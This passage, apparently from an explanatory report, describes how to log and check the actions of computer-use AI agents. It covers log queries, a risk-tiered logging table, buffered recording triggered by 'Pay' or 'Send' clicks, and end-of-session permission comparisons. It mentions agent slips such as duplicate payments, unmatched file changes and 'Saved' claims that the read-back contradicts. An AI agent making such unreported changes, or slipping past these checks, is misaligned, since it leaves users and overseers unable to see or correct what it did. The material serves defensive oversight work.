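Software can do most of the reading instead. Ersoy and colleagues wrote database queries that check whether an action appears in the log, is missing or occurs exactly once. For a task to buy the best-reviewed water bottle, the queries check that the agent added the right bottle to the cart exactly once and clicked the checkout button. A similar query could find an agent that clicked "Pay" twice.

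Queries like these work only if someone knows what to look for. One of the test websites secretly adds a warranty to the cart, and the researchers could check for it because they had built the site. On an unfamiliar site, it would be better to compare the cart's contents before checkout with what the user asked for.

Software could compare the logs and report every input that the page didn't receive, every changed file with no matching action, and every "Saved" message that the read-back contradicts. If the comparisons work well, a reviewer might have five mismatches to examine instead of a thousand log entries.

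### What to log first

Logging should depend on how much harm a step could do. Chen, Liu and colleagues take a similar view of human oversight: logging and a check afterwards may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval. For logs, a reasonable order would be:

| Type of step | Examples | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Reading, scrolling, searching | Inputs with their step number, element, window and focus |
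| Changes that are easy to reverse | Editing a draft, moving a file | Also file-system changes, clipboard fingerprints and one read-back |
| Changes that are hard to reverse, or that affect other people | Payments, messages, permissions, permanent deletion | Also a DOM snapshot before the step, screen recording, network traffic, repeated read-backs and the service's own log |

A developer who can add only two things should choose the detailed action log and a read-back after each consequential step. The action log adds little overhead and records what the agent did, and the read-back is the most direct check on what was stored. If the harness already takes a new image just before each click, as in Xu's proposed check, it should save that image too.

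Full logging has to begin before the irreversible step, but the harness may detect that step only as it happens. One solution is to log everything continuously and hold only the last minute in temporary storage. When the agent clicks a button such as "Pay" or "Send", or the browser sends a request like those that ClawBench blocks, the harness saves that minute and continues full logging until the last read-back. Otherwise it deletes the recording, which also limits how much private data it keeps.

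A false alarm only uses some storage, so the triggers can be broad. They will still miss some steps, such as a privacy switch that takes effect without a "Save" button. The harness could also compare important settings and permissions at the start and end of every session to catch such steps. The comparison would miss a change that the agent reversed before the session ended, but it would find a profile that the agent had left public.
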